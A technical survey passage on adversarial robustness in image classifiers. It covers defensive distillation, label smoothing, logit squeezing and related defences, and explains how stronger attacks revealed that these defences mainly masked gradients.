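An early attempt, defensive distillation, took its soft labels from another network. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed three steps:

1. Train a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature $T$, for example 100.
2. Run this network on the training images and keep its output probabilities as soft labels.
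3. Train a second network on those labels at the same temperature, then set $T$ back to 1 and use it as the classifier.

The test attack changes a few pixels by any amount to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.9% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.9% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10.

The reason, according to *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), is that the second network learns to make up for the division by $T$ with logits about $T$ times larger, which stay large when $T$ returns to 1. On MNIST, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it. Logits that large make the softmax gradient vanish, as in the model by Atzmon and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ before taking gradients and simplified the rule for choosing pixels.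 Their attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45, so distillation had not made the network harder to fool.

Attackers could fool distilled networks without that repair. According to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), FGSM failed when run directly on a distilled network, but FGSM examples made on an undistilled substitute fooled it at every temperature tested. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner then introduced three attacks, including the original Carlini-Wagner attack, and all three succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

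In 2016, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow proposed replacing distillation with plain label smoothing, which takes less compute because it needs no first network. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that smoothing helped against FGSM but not against a slower, more precise iterative attack.

### Choosing which wrong class gets the probability

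Ordinary label smoothing treats all wrong classes alike. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, asked whether some other split would protect better. They take a share $\alpha$ of the probability away from the correct class, which leaves a true-class mass of $1-\alpha$, and hand it out in one of four ways. Suppose a network gives an image of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −2 for truck, and $\alpha$ is 0.1:

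| Variant | Where the 0.1 goes | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Evenly to all wrong classes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | To the class with the lowest logit | 0 | 0.10 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 5 | Mostly to classes with low logits | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| Second-best | To the wrong class with the highest logit | 0.10 | 0 |

The adversarial variant is named after a game like the one in adversarial training, except that the adversary changes the label instead of the image. The loss is highest when the entire allowed share $\alpha$ goes to the class with the lowest predicted probability. The Boltzmann variant gives a wrong class $k$ a share proportional to $e^{-z_k/T}$. It becomes the adversarial variant as $T$ approaches zero and standard smoothing as $T$ approaches infinity.

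All four amount to a penalty on the logits. If $q'$ is the distribution of the removed probability, the smoothed loss equals

$$L_{CE} + \alpha\Big(z_y - \sum_k q'_k z_k\Big)$$

In the adversarial variant, the bracket is the gap between the correct logit and the lowest one. In the second-best variant, it is the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one, which an attacker has to close. Training with the second-best variant therefore encourages the network to shrink this gap. According to the linear estimate of robustness, this can help only if the gradients shrink faster than the gap.

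Goibert and Dohmatob concluded that label smoothing always beat ordinary training and could compete with adversarial training. Their results for a small network, LeNet, on SVHN are less encouraging. BIM, the basic iterative method, applies FGSM repeatedly and is closely related to PGD. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the two BIM budgets are about 13/255 and 51/255.

| Accuracy on SVHN (%) | Clean | BIM, budget 0.05 | BIM, budget 0.2 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
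|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial smoothing, true-class mass 0.6 | 87.9 | 47.0 | 43.5 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Adversarial training | 83.1 | 41.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Quadrupling the perturbation budget should greatly reduce any network's accuracy. It did for the adversarially trained network, but the smoothed network lost only 3.5 points. The small drop more plausibly means that BIM got stuck than that the network was robust. Under DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, the smoothed network did worse than the ordinary one.

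These tests set no fixed limit on how much DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack could change an image. Without a limit, an attack can always succeed eventually, so the remaining accuracy mostly measures how often the search stopped too soon. Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledge in a footnote that they ran too few Carlini-Wagner iterations on their SVHN network and their CIFAR-10 ResNet, and that more would have broken both. The highest accuracy on that ResNet under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 23.1%, with Boltzmann smoothing.

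### Smoothing or squeezing with added noise

Shafahi and colleagues made the boldest version of the claim, that simple regularisers could match adversarial training or beat it. They tried two. One was heavy label smoothing, with a true-class mass as low as 0.145 on ten classes. The other was logit squeezing, which keeps one-hot targets but adds a penalty on the size of the logits $z$ across each training batch:

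$$L_{CE} + \beta\,\lVert z \rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert z \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. In both cases they also added fresh Gaussian noise to the training images. For CIFAR-10, its standard deviation was 20 or 30 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Their CIFAR-10 networks were Wide ResNets, and the attacks had the usual budget of 8/255.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
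|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, true-class mass 0.145, noise 20 | 92.9 | 43.0 | 41.3 |
| Smoothing, true-class mass 0.145, noise 30 | 90.7 | 53.9 | 40.7 |
| Smoothing, true-class mass 0.28, noise 30 | 90.2 | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| Squeezing, $\beta$ = 10, noise 20 | 92.7 | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| Squeezing, $\beta$ = 10, noise 30 | 90.5 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.9 |

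The headline comparison, from the margin-loss column, is between logit squeezing at about 50% and adversarial training at about 47%. Label smoothing never got above 43% in that column, so it did worse than adversarial training. It looks better than adversarial training only in the PGD-20 column, in the one row where the results under the two losses differ by 13 points.

On CIFAR-100, a squeezed network had 30.9% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 17.1% for an adversarially trained one. However, the adversarial training used only two attack steps, so it was a weak baseline. On MNIST, the best smoothed network reached 83.6% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

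### Why the noise was needed

Without noise, neither regulariser worked at all. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, networks trained with smoothing alone had 0% accuracy under PGD-40 at every level of smoothing that Shafahi and colleagues tried. Noise alone didn't do much either. The combination was another matter:

| Robust accuracy on MNIST (%), by noise level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
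|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, true-class mass 0.82 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 66.3 |
| One-hot targets | not given | not given | 2.9 | 11.8 | 13.7 |

Shafahi and colleagues explain this by where the training images lie. Soft labels control the network's outputs at those images, but an attacker moves to nearby points that don't look like natural photographs. Adding noisy copies of the images extends training to some of these points. With noise, label smoothing shrank the gradients and made those of different classes point in more similar directions. Logit squeezing with noise also shrank the gradients, but it slightly widened the logit gap.

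Noise needs the soft labels, probably because cross-entropy with a one-hot target hardly distinguishes a logit gap of 10 from one of 15, so the logits can swing widely between noisy copies of an image with almost no change in the loss. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at a particular gap and rises on either side of it. The easiest way to keep the loss low is then to produce an output that barely changes across the noisy copies, which means small gradients. Squeezing penalizes large swings more directly.

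Random noise is a weak substitute for adversarial examples in training because it shifts the network's scores far less than an attack can. For a linear score with weights $w$, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ typically shifts the score by $\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2$, whereas an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can shift it by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. With 3,072 weights of equal size, $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is about 55 times $\lVert w\rVert_2$. Noise with $\sigma = 30$ therefore typically shifts the score by $30\lVert w\rVert_2$, while an attack with $\varepsilon = 8$ can shift it by about $440\lVert w\rVert_2$.

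Shafahi and colleagues knew that their networks might be defeating PGD without being robust, and they ran several checks on one squeezed network. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero when given an unlimited budget, while nine random restarts lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. Increasing the number of steps under the margin loss lowered accuracy more, from 49.7% after 20 steps to 42.4% after 100 and 40.9% after 1,000. The researchers acknowledged that this was worse than adversarial training. They also plotted the loss around eight images and saw no convoluted surface.

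These checks are weaker than they look. They varied the restarts and the steps separately, and the combination is what matters. One of their other runs should have raised suspicion as well: a smoothed network with a true-class mass of 0.19 kept 33.9% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 2.0% under FGSM. Twenty small steps should not do less harm than a single large one. (Something else may have gone wrong in that run, since the network was also at chance level on examples transferred from another model.)

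### Logit pairing and squeezing under a thorough attack

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced logit squeezing, though its main proposal was to penalise differences between the logits of two images. Adversarial logit pairing compares an image with its own adversarial version, while clean logit pairing compares two clean images and so, like squeezing, needs no adversarial examples. The paper reported that clean pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets, and that adversarial pairing raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

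In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) retrained the low-compute variants with Gaussian noise and attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset. They first ran PGD with its default settings, then searched for a better step size and number of steps, and then repeated the improved attack from many random starting points. The budgets were 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual size.

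| Robust accuracy (%) | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | The same, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

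On CIFAR-10, squeezing did much better than adversarial training under the default attack but worse under the strong attack. The MNIST attack went from 40 steps of size 2.55 to 200 steps of size 50, and then to 10,000 restarts. Adversarial training lost less than five points to the restarts.

So many starts were necessary because the loss surfaces had many local maxima, where every small step lowers the loss and PGD stops. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the highest loss PGD reached from each of 10,000 starting points around single images. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have more. For some images, only a few starts exceeded this threshold. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them did no better, and left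 the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy.

Squeezing also failed on Tiny ImageNet, where its robust accuracy dropped from 12.8% to 0.8%. Results for adversarial logit pairing were more mixed. A model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6% on Tiny ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 pairing alone kept 10.7%, a few points more than adversarial training. This kind of pairing still uses adversarial examples, so it doesn't avoid the computation needed to generate them.

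The results of Mosbach and colleagues almost completely overturn those of Shafahi and colleagues on MNIST. One of Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed networks had the same nominal penalty weight, noise and budget as the one Mosbach and colleagues attacked, and it scored 72.4% under PGD-40, close to the 70.6% in the table. Shafahi and colleagues had also noticed that squeezing, smoothing and adversarial training all left about 400 of the 1,024 units inactive in one layer of an MNIST network. They took this as a sign that the methods work alike, but the final accuracies of 5% and 88% suggest otherwise. The match is looser for CIFAR-10, because Shafahi and colleagues used a much larger network, more noise and a far heavier penalty. Their squeezed network may have some real robustness, but its 40.9% accuracy was measured under an attack that lacked the combination that broke the other networks.

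### A smoothed network that looked 75% robust

Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing alone, without the noise. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing factor of 0.9, which gives the true class a mass of 0.19, because this factor gave the best accuracy under PGD-20. The protection became noticeable at factors above 0.3, where the true-class mass is 0.73, and grew as the factor increased.

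Smoothing compressed the logits about as much as the loss predicts. They ranged from roughly −5 to 15 with one-hot targets and from −0.08 to 0.7 with the factor of 0.9, close to the preferred gap of 0.75. For comparison, Fu and colleagues attacked a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training. All the attacks in this table had a budget of 8/255:

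| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.7 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| FGSM | 67.2 | 56.9 | 64.9 |
| PGD-10 | 64.0 | 52.3 | 56.1 |
| PGD-20 | 74.8 | 51.2 | 55.1 |
| PGD-40 | 73.2 | 51.1 | 55.9 |
| CW-20 (PGD with the margin loss) | 74.1 | 50.7 | 53.7 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.0 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 6.9 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
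| Output Diversified Initialization | 0.15 | 49.1 | 52.7 |

The last three attacks cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 25% or less, and two of them cut it to under 7%. They lowered the other two networks' accuracy by at most about 2.5 points compared with PGD-20. A researcher who stopped at the sixth row would have reported that the smoothed network had 95% clean accuracy and 74% robust accuracy after training with an ordinary amount of compute, far better than adversarial training could achieve.

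The original Carlini-Wagner attack gave different results from the PGD version of the same name. Fu and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the final change to 140/255, so the numbers are not comparable with those in the table. The attack does not limit the change during the search, so it can start from any image. This mattered for the smoothed network, which kept 37.8% accuracy when the search began at the original image but 8.5% when it began at an all-black image. The starting image made little difference for adversarial training (43.1% and 42.1%) or TRADES (52.7% and 51.3%).

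Transferred examples were just as damaging. Fu and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary network, trained without smoothing or adversarial training, and tested the other networks on the resulting examples. The smoothed network classified 8.2% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained network 85.2%. When the attacker instead ran PGD-20 on the smoothed network itself, that network's accuracy was 74.8%. The attack was much stronger when it ignored the smoothed network's weights, which makes this a very clear case of gradient masking. The smoothed network had adversarial examples in much the same places as an ordinary network, but its own gradients led away from them.

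Shafahi and colleagues had reported the opposite for transferred attacks, with 73% accuracy for a smoothed network and 64% for an adversarially trained one. But their adversarial examples came from an adversarially trained network. Attacks transfer best between similar networks, and that source is much more similar to the adversarially trained target than to the smoothed one. The noise in their training may also have helped the smoothed network.

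Fu and colleagues still recommend label smoothing when a developer needs a low level of protection quickly. The transfer result makes this recommendation hard to accept, because adversarial examples made with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which anyone can train, fooled the smoothed network more than 90% of the time.

### Why a new loss did not help but restarts and larger steps did

Switching PGD-20 from cross-entropy to the margin loss changed the smoothed network's accuracy by less than one point. The margin loss repairs a particular fault, the vanishing gradient of an overconfident network, and the smoothed network doesn't have it. On a typical clean image it gives the correct class a probability of about 0.19 and each other class 0.09. The cross-entropy gradient is then roughly

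$$-0.81\,\nabla z_y + 0.09\sum_{i\neq y}\nabla z_i$$

which is nowhere near zero. The margin gradient is $-\nabla z_y + \nabla z_j$ for the best wrong class $j$. Both mainly push the correct logit down, and both start from the same kind of point and take the same small steps. If that route ends at a local maximum short of a wrong answer, it probably does so for either loss. Distillation had the reverse problem, with enormous logits and vanished gradients, which is why rescaling was enough to break it.

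Larger steps can jump over a local maximum. Fu and colleagues use a step size of $2\varepsilon/k$ for PGD with $k$ steps, so PGD-20 takes smaller steps than PGD-10, and the smoothed network's accuracy was 11 points higher under PGD-20. Under Auto-PGD, whose first steps are twenty times as large as those of PGD-20, its accuracy was 6.9%.

Restarts help an attack by trying other routes, but how the attacker picks the starting points matters. MultiTargeted used 18 random starts, aiming at a different wrong class each time, and left 25.0% accuracy. Output Diversified Initialization used 20 starts with the same number and size of steps, but chose starting points where the network's logits would differ, and left 0.15%. Random starting points probably produce similar logits because random changes mostly cancel out in thousands of dimensions, which is also why random noise is a poor substitute for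 an attack. Starting points chosen to change the logits are much more varied.

Fu and colleagues rank changing the starting point as the most effective remedy, followed by taking larger steps and then changing the loss. The ranking is rough because MultiTargeted used restarts as well as a new loss, so even its 25.0% overstates what new losses achieve by themselves. Fu and colleagues say they don't know why smoothing bends the loss surface this way. *Imbalanced Gradients* offers an explanation, a conflict between the two terms of the margin loss, but they find it too sweeping. The Auto-PGD result supports them, since that attack broke the network with plain cross-entropy.

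## Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation with heavily smoothed labels

Label smoothing alone left networks with almost no robustness, but developers can also combine it with adversarial examples. Around 2019, researchers proposed three defences that train on heavily smoothed labels and adversarial examples that take little compute to generate. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was between 60% and 75%, compared with less than 50% for multi-step adversarial training at the time. Under later attacks, all three were less accurate than multi-step adversarial training.

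### Bilateral Adversarial Training

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, started from two measurements on CIFAR-10. A network trained against two large attack steps was about as accurate under PGD-100 (46.2%) as one trained against the usual seven small steps (47.2%). Adversarial training also cut the mean squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the image from 395 to 3.8. They inferred that small gradients might matter more than strong training attacks, so a one-step attack could be enough if something else kept the gradients small.

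Wang and Zhang's intuition was that gradient-based attacks will probably fail on tiny gradients, no matter how many steps they take. But small gradients are a risky goal, because gradient masking can make these attacks fail in the same way without making the model robust.

Bilateral Adversarial Training changes both the image and the label. It moves the image to a random point within the perturbation budget, then takes one full-budget step towards the "most confusing" class, the wrong class with the highest probability. The random start prevents label leaking, where a network picks up the correct class from the pattern of the perturbation instead of from the picture. Leaking was severe in a network trained on plain FGSM examples, which classified 99.1% of FGSM images correctly but only 55.2% of clean ones, and had zero accuracy under PGD-7. With the random start and the most confusing class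 as target, accuracy under PGD-7 was 46.8%.

To make an adversarial label, Wang and Zhang move probability mostly to the classes the network considers least likely, much like the Boltzmann variant of Goibert and Dohmatob. With $v_k = -\log p_k$ for each wrong class, and $v_{MC}$ for the most confusing one, they divide the removed probability $r$ as

$$y'_k = r\,\frac{v_k - v_{MC} + \gamma}{\sum_{j \neq y}\,(v_j - v_{MC} + \gamma)}$$

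where $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.01. In the earlier example of a cat image, nearly all of $r$ would go to truck. The amount $r$ is as large as possible while the correct class keeps at least $\beta$ times the probability of any other class. With ten classes and $\beta = 9$, the true-class mass lies between 0.5, when all wrong classes are equally likely and the formula reduces to label smoothing, and about 0.9, when one class takes everything.

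The labels produced most of the gain. With the new image attack and one-hot targets, accuracy under PGD-20 was 43.4%, below the 47.6% of multi-step adversarial training. Uniform smoothing with a true-class mass of 0.5 raised it to 53.3%, and the adversarial labels raised it to 55.3%. The best network got 63.7% under PGD-100 and 61.4% after 1,000 steps. Oddly, this network was trained with a budget of only 4/255, yet it did better against attacks of 8/255 than networks trained at 8/255. On SVHN, the method reached 59.1% under PGD-100, compared with 42.1% for multi-step training.

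Results on ImageNet were less stable. Wang and Zhang used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and needed two-step training because one-step training caused severe masking. Their largest network's accuracy fell from 19.8% under PGD-10 to 7.4% under PGD-100. The latter matched the accuracy of a competing model trained on 128 graphics processors, while theirs used eight. But against attacks aimed at a random wrong class, the competing model's accuracy was 41.7%, compared with 26.6% for theirs.

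### Feature Scattering

The same two researchers next removed the label from the attack altogether. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, argued that ordinary attacks push each image towards the nearest decision boundary, which encourages label leaking and ignores how the images in a batch relate to one another. Feature Scattering perturbs the whole batch together:

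1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the network's outputs for the clean and the altered images, and the cosine distance $c_{ij}$ between the outputs for clean image $i$ and altered image $j$.
3. Find the cheapest way to match the clean set to the altered set. The total cost is the optimal transport distance,
$$D = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$
where $T_{ij}$ is the share of clean image $i$ matched to altered image $j$, and the shares for each image add up to a fixed amount.
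4. Move every altered image by one full-budget step in the direction that increases $D$.
5. Train on the altered images with smoothed labels that have a true-class mass of 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, the trained network had 70.5% accuracy under PGD-20 and 68.6% under PGD-100. Under PGD-100, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 46.2%, about twice the 22.3% of multi-step adversarial training, and its accuracy on SVHN was 52.0%, compared with 46.0% for multi-step adversarial training.

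Zhang and Wang attributed their method's robustness to the new perturbation. To test this, they replaced it with random noise or with an ordinary label-guided attack and kept everything else the same. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 29.9% with noise, 56.0% with the label-guided attack and 70.5% with Feature Scattering. All three networks trained on smoothed labels, so the comparison does not measure how much the labels contributed. The noise result should have been a warning, since Shafahi and colleagues had also obtained high PGD scores from noise and smoothing. The noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 29.9% to 18.3% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 20.

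The main results also contain warning signs. Under a 100-step attack, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered Feature Scattering's accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 16 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy by 11 points. None of these changes lowered the accuracy of multi-step adversarial training by more than two points.

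### Adversarial Interpolation Training

Adversarial Interpolation Training, by Zhang and Xu, generates each altered image together with an altered label and trains the network on the pair. Its code release, *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"*, includes a trained CIFAR-10 network, so other researchers could attack the original network instead of a copy.

It had the highest PGD scores of the three. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) measured 75.3% accuracy under PGD-100 on 1,000 test images. The other figures in this table come from Wang and Zhang and from Zhang and Wang.

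| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | 88.0 | 47.2 | 48.1 |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 92.9 | 63.7 | 60.7 |
| Feature Scattering | 90.0 | 68.6 | 60.6 |
| Adversarial Interpolation Training | 91.0 | 75.3 | 68.9 |

### An attack that uses only the predicted class

Chen and Gu designed RayS for an attacker who can submit images and learn the predicted class, but not the probabilities, gradients or weights. It looks for the direction in which the network's answer changes soonest:

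1. Assign +1 or −1 to every pixel value. Together these signs define a direction in which to move the image. Find the distance at which the predicted class changes.
2. Flip the signs in one block of pixel values, and query the network at the best distance found so far along the new direction.
3. If the answer is still correct, discard the flip. This costs only one query.
4. If the answer is wrong, keep the flip and use binary search to find the shorter distance at which the answer first changes.
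5. Repeat with smaller and smaller blocks. The attack succeeds if the best distance falls within the budget.

Chen and Gu allowed 40,000 queries per image and ran several other attacks on the same networks for comparison.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | PGD-100 | CW-100 | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | 50.6 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
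| Feature Scattering | 70.4 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation Training | 75.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 46.9 |

RayS was slightly weaker than PGD on the first two networks, as expected for an attack with so little information. On Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation Training, accuracy was 26 and 28 points lower under RayS than under PGD, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

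Square Attack uses no gradients, yet its results on these two networks are almost identical to those of CW-100. Both attacks use the margin loss, so the loss itself must be a poor guide to where the errors are. Chen and Gu explain why with an example. In their example, the correct class has a probability of 0.4 for each of two altered images. One rival class has 0.39 for the first image, while nine rivals have 0.067 each for the second. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for both, although the first image is much closer to being misclassified. They expect similar cases for the margin loss. RayS avoids the problem because it compares distances to actual errors.

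### Imbalanced gradients

The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one from the best wrong logit and one from the correct logit:

$$\nabla_x L_{margin} = \nabla_x z_{max} + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one part is so much larger than the other that it steers the attack away from the errors.

They illustrate this with a classifier that has a single input $x$ and two logits. The attacker starts at $x = 0$, where the correct logit $z_1$ is higher, and may move to any point between −2 and +2. Near the start, both logits fall as $x$ increases, but $z_1$ falls faster, say by 3 per unit compared with 1 for $z_2$. The margin $z_2 - z_1$ then rises by 2 per unit to the right, so an attack that maximises the margin moves right and ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct. The classifier's error is near −2. An attack that maximises $z_2$ regardless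 of $z_1$ moves left from the start and reaches it.

The margin rises to the right, so it must first get worse on the way to −2. An imbalanced gradient is therefore a kind of local-maximum problem, but one where the gradient of part of the loss still points the right way. Against logit squeezing, Mosbach and colleagues needed thousands of random starts to get past the local maxima. Restarts hardly help here. PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each left Adversarial Interpolation Training with 70.7% accuracy, compared with 72.5% under ordinary PGD.

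Real images have thousands of inputs, and the two gradients can conflict on any of them. To test whether this matters, Ma and colleagues ran PGD-20 on several CIFAR-10 networks with the full margin loss and with each of its two parts alone. On a network trained with multi-step adversarial training, either part alone made a weaker attack than the full loss, as expected. On Bilateral Adversarial Training, Feature Scattering, Adversarial Interpolation Training and the model by Kim and Wang, raising the best wrong logit alone worked better than the full margin loss. Cross-entropy did about as well as lowering the correct logit alone, which suggests that the correct logit's gradient set the direction of both standard attacks.

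Softened labels may well produce this imbalance. Smoothing trains a network to give all wrong classes equal logits, so those logits respond less to changes in the image, and the highest wrong-class logit contributes little to the gradient. Ma and colleagues tested this on a network without adversarial training. Smoothing that left a probability of about 0.5 on the true class raised the network's accuracy under PGD from zero to 10.9%, but its accuracy under an attack designed for imbalanced gradients stayed at zero.

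That attack, Margin Decomposition, uses its first 20 steps to either raise the best wrong logit or lower the correct one, switching between the two from one restart to the next. It then optimizes the full margin loss for 80 steps. It reduced the accuracy of Bilateral Adversarial Training from 61.2% under PGD to 39.4%, that of Feature Scattering from 69.4% to 42.2%, and that of Adversarial Interpolation Training from 73.1% to 45.1%. The accuracy of multi-step adversarial training fell by less than one percentage point.

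Ma and colleagues attacked 17 defences and counted 6 as affected, because Margin Decomposition left their accuracy more than two points below that of the best other untargeted attack. These were the three defences with softened labels, Kim and Wang's model, and two others that use neither smoothing nor mixed labels. One of those two, max-margin adversarial training, pushes the decision boundary away from each image, and Ma and colleagues think this also makes the wrong classes too uniform.

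The two-point rule does not isolate imbalance, because Margin Decomposition differs from PGD in more than the loss. Its steps begin at 16/255, twenty times the size of the PGD steps in the comparison, and Ma and colleagues found that large initial steps clearly helped. Their experiment with separate parts of the loss is better evidence, because it kept the rest of the attack the same. Their numerical measure of imbalance is also a rough guide. By that measure, the MART defence was more imbalanced than Kim and Wang's model, but PGD overestimated MART's robustness by only about 4 points, compared with 21 for Kim and Wang's model.

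The three softened-label defences passed the usual checks for gradient masking. PGD did more damage than FGSM, and PGD with an unlimited budget succeeded on every image. Examples transferred from ordinary networks did less damage than PGD, as did SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from queries. Sampling 100,000 random points around each image on which PGD had failed revealed no errors. RayS shows how much the query-only check depends on the choice of attack. SPSA follows a loss, so it can fail for the same reason PGD does, and it became 15 to 17 points more effective on two of the networks when Ma and colleagues ran it with their two-stage loss.

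### Mask-AT, a defence built to hide its errors

Each of these three defences combines several ideas, so we can't tell from their results alone what smoothing does in each. To study this, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) built a much simpler defence, Mask-AT, in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. For each training image, Mask-AT adds uniform noise of up to $\eta$ times the perturbation budget of 8/255, takes one FGSM step, clips the result back into the budget, and trains on it with a smoothed label.

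With one-hot targets, larger values of $\eta$ improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness, and at $\eta = 6$ a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had zero accuracy under PGD-20. Naseer and colleagues then kept $\eta$ at 6 and changed only the labels. Softening them until the true-class mass was 0.25 raised accuracy under the same attack to about 75%.

The training examples are so weak because the noise is large. At $\eta = 6$, the noise on two thirds of the pixel values is more than twice the budget. If the FGSM step is one budget long, it can't reverse noise of that size, and clipping leaves those values at the upper or lower edge of the budget, depending on the sign of the noise. Mask-AT therefore trains mostly on random noise with soft labels, much like the method of Shafahi and colleagues. When Naseer and colleagues replaced the FGSM step with a ten-step attack, most of the masking disappeared.

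The 75% figure greatly overstated the method's robustness. Naseer and colleagues used the same method to train a larger network, a WideResNet, and measured 72.9% accuracy under PGD-100 and 64.6% under CW-100. Their own attack reduced its accuracy to 29.7%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 39.5% under PGD-100, 25.2% under CW-100 and 1.6% under their attack.

### Does smoothing always weaken the gradient?

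Naseer and colleagues explain the masking with the proposition that smoothed labels always give weaker training gradients than one-hot targets. They argue that a smoothed target is always closer to the prediction than a one-hot target is, so the gradient for each logit would be smaller.

This is false for confident predictions. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of the correct class and $m$ its true-class mass. The gradient has size $1 - p$ with a one-hot target and $|p - m|$ with a smoothed one. Smoothing gives the larger gradient whenever

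$$p > \frac{1 + m}{2}$$

With $m = 0.5$, the smoothed label gives a larger gradient than the one-hot label when the true class's predicted probability is above 0.75. At $p = 0.9$, the one-hot gradient has magnitude 0.1 and the smoothed gradient 0.4. The smoothed gradient is also larger for any wrong class whose predicted probability is less than half its smoothed target.

The proposition holds near the end of successful training, when predictions are close to their smoothed targets. Even then it doesn't explain why attacks fail, because attackers can use a one-hot target, and the resulting gradient doesn't vanish on a heavily smoothed network. Any weakness must come from how the logits respond to the image, which the proposition doesn't cover. The case against smoothing in Mask-AT therefore rests on the experiment, and the account by Ma and colleagues explains it more plausibly.

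### The guided attack

The guided attack that exposed Mask-AT's weakness takes a direction from a surrogate, a second network trained without masking. Unlike an ordinary transfer attack, which would use only the surrogate, it uses the weights of both networks and recomputes the gradient through both at every step.

Its loss has two terms. Write $f$ for the logits of the network under attack, $h$ for those of the surrogate, and $S$ for cosine similarity. The attack raises $L_{nce} - L_{cd}$, where

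$$L_{cd} = -\log \frac{e^{S(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}{e^{S(f(x),\,f(x'))} + e^{S(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}$$

Lowering $L_{cd}$ makes the target's logits on the altered image more like the surrogate's and less like its own logits on the clean image. The other term, $L_{nce}$, multiplies the two networks' logits class by class, divides by the length of the target's logit vector to remove the effect of logit scale, and takes the cross-entropy of the result. Raising $L_{nce}$ pushes both networks towards a wrong answer.

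Naseer and colleagues ran 50 steps of this attack on Feature Scattering. The last column shows multi-step adversarial training with one-hot targets under the guided attack.

| Accuracy (%) | Feature Scattering, PGD-100 | Feature Scattering, CW-100 | Feature Scattering, guided | Multi-step training, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6 | 60.6 | 40.9 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.0 | 24.6 | 1.1 | 23.0 |
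| SVHN | 25.7 | 19.3 | 19.0 | 46.0 |

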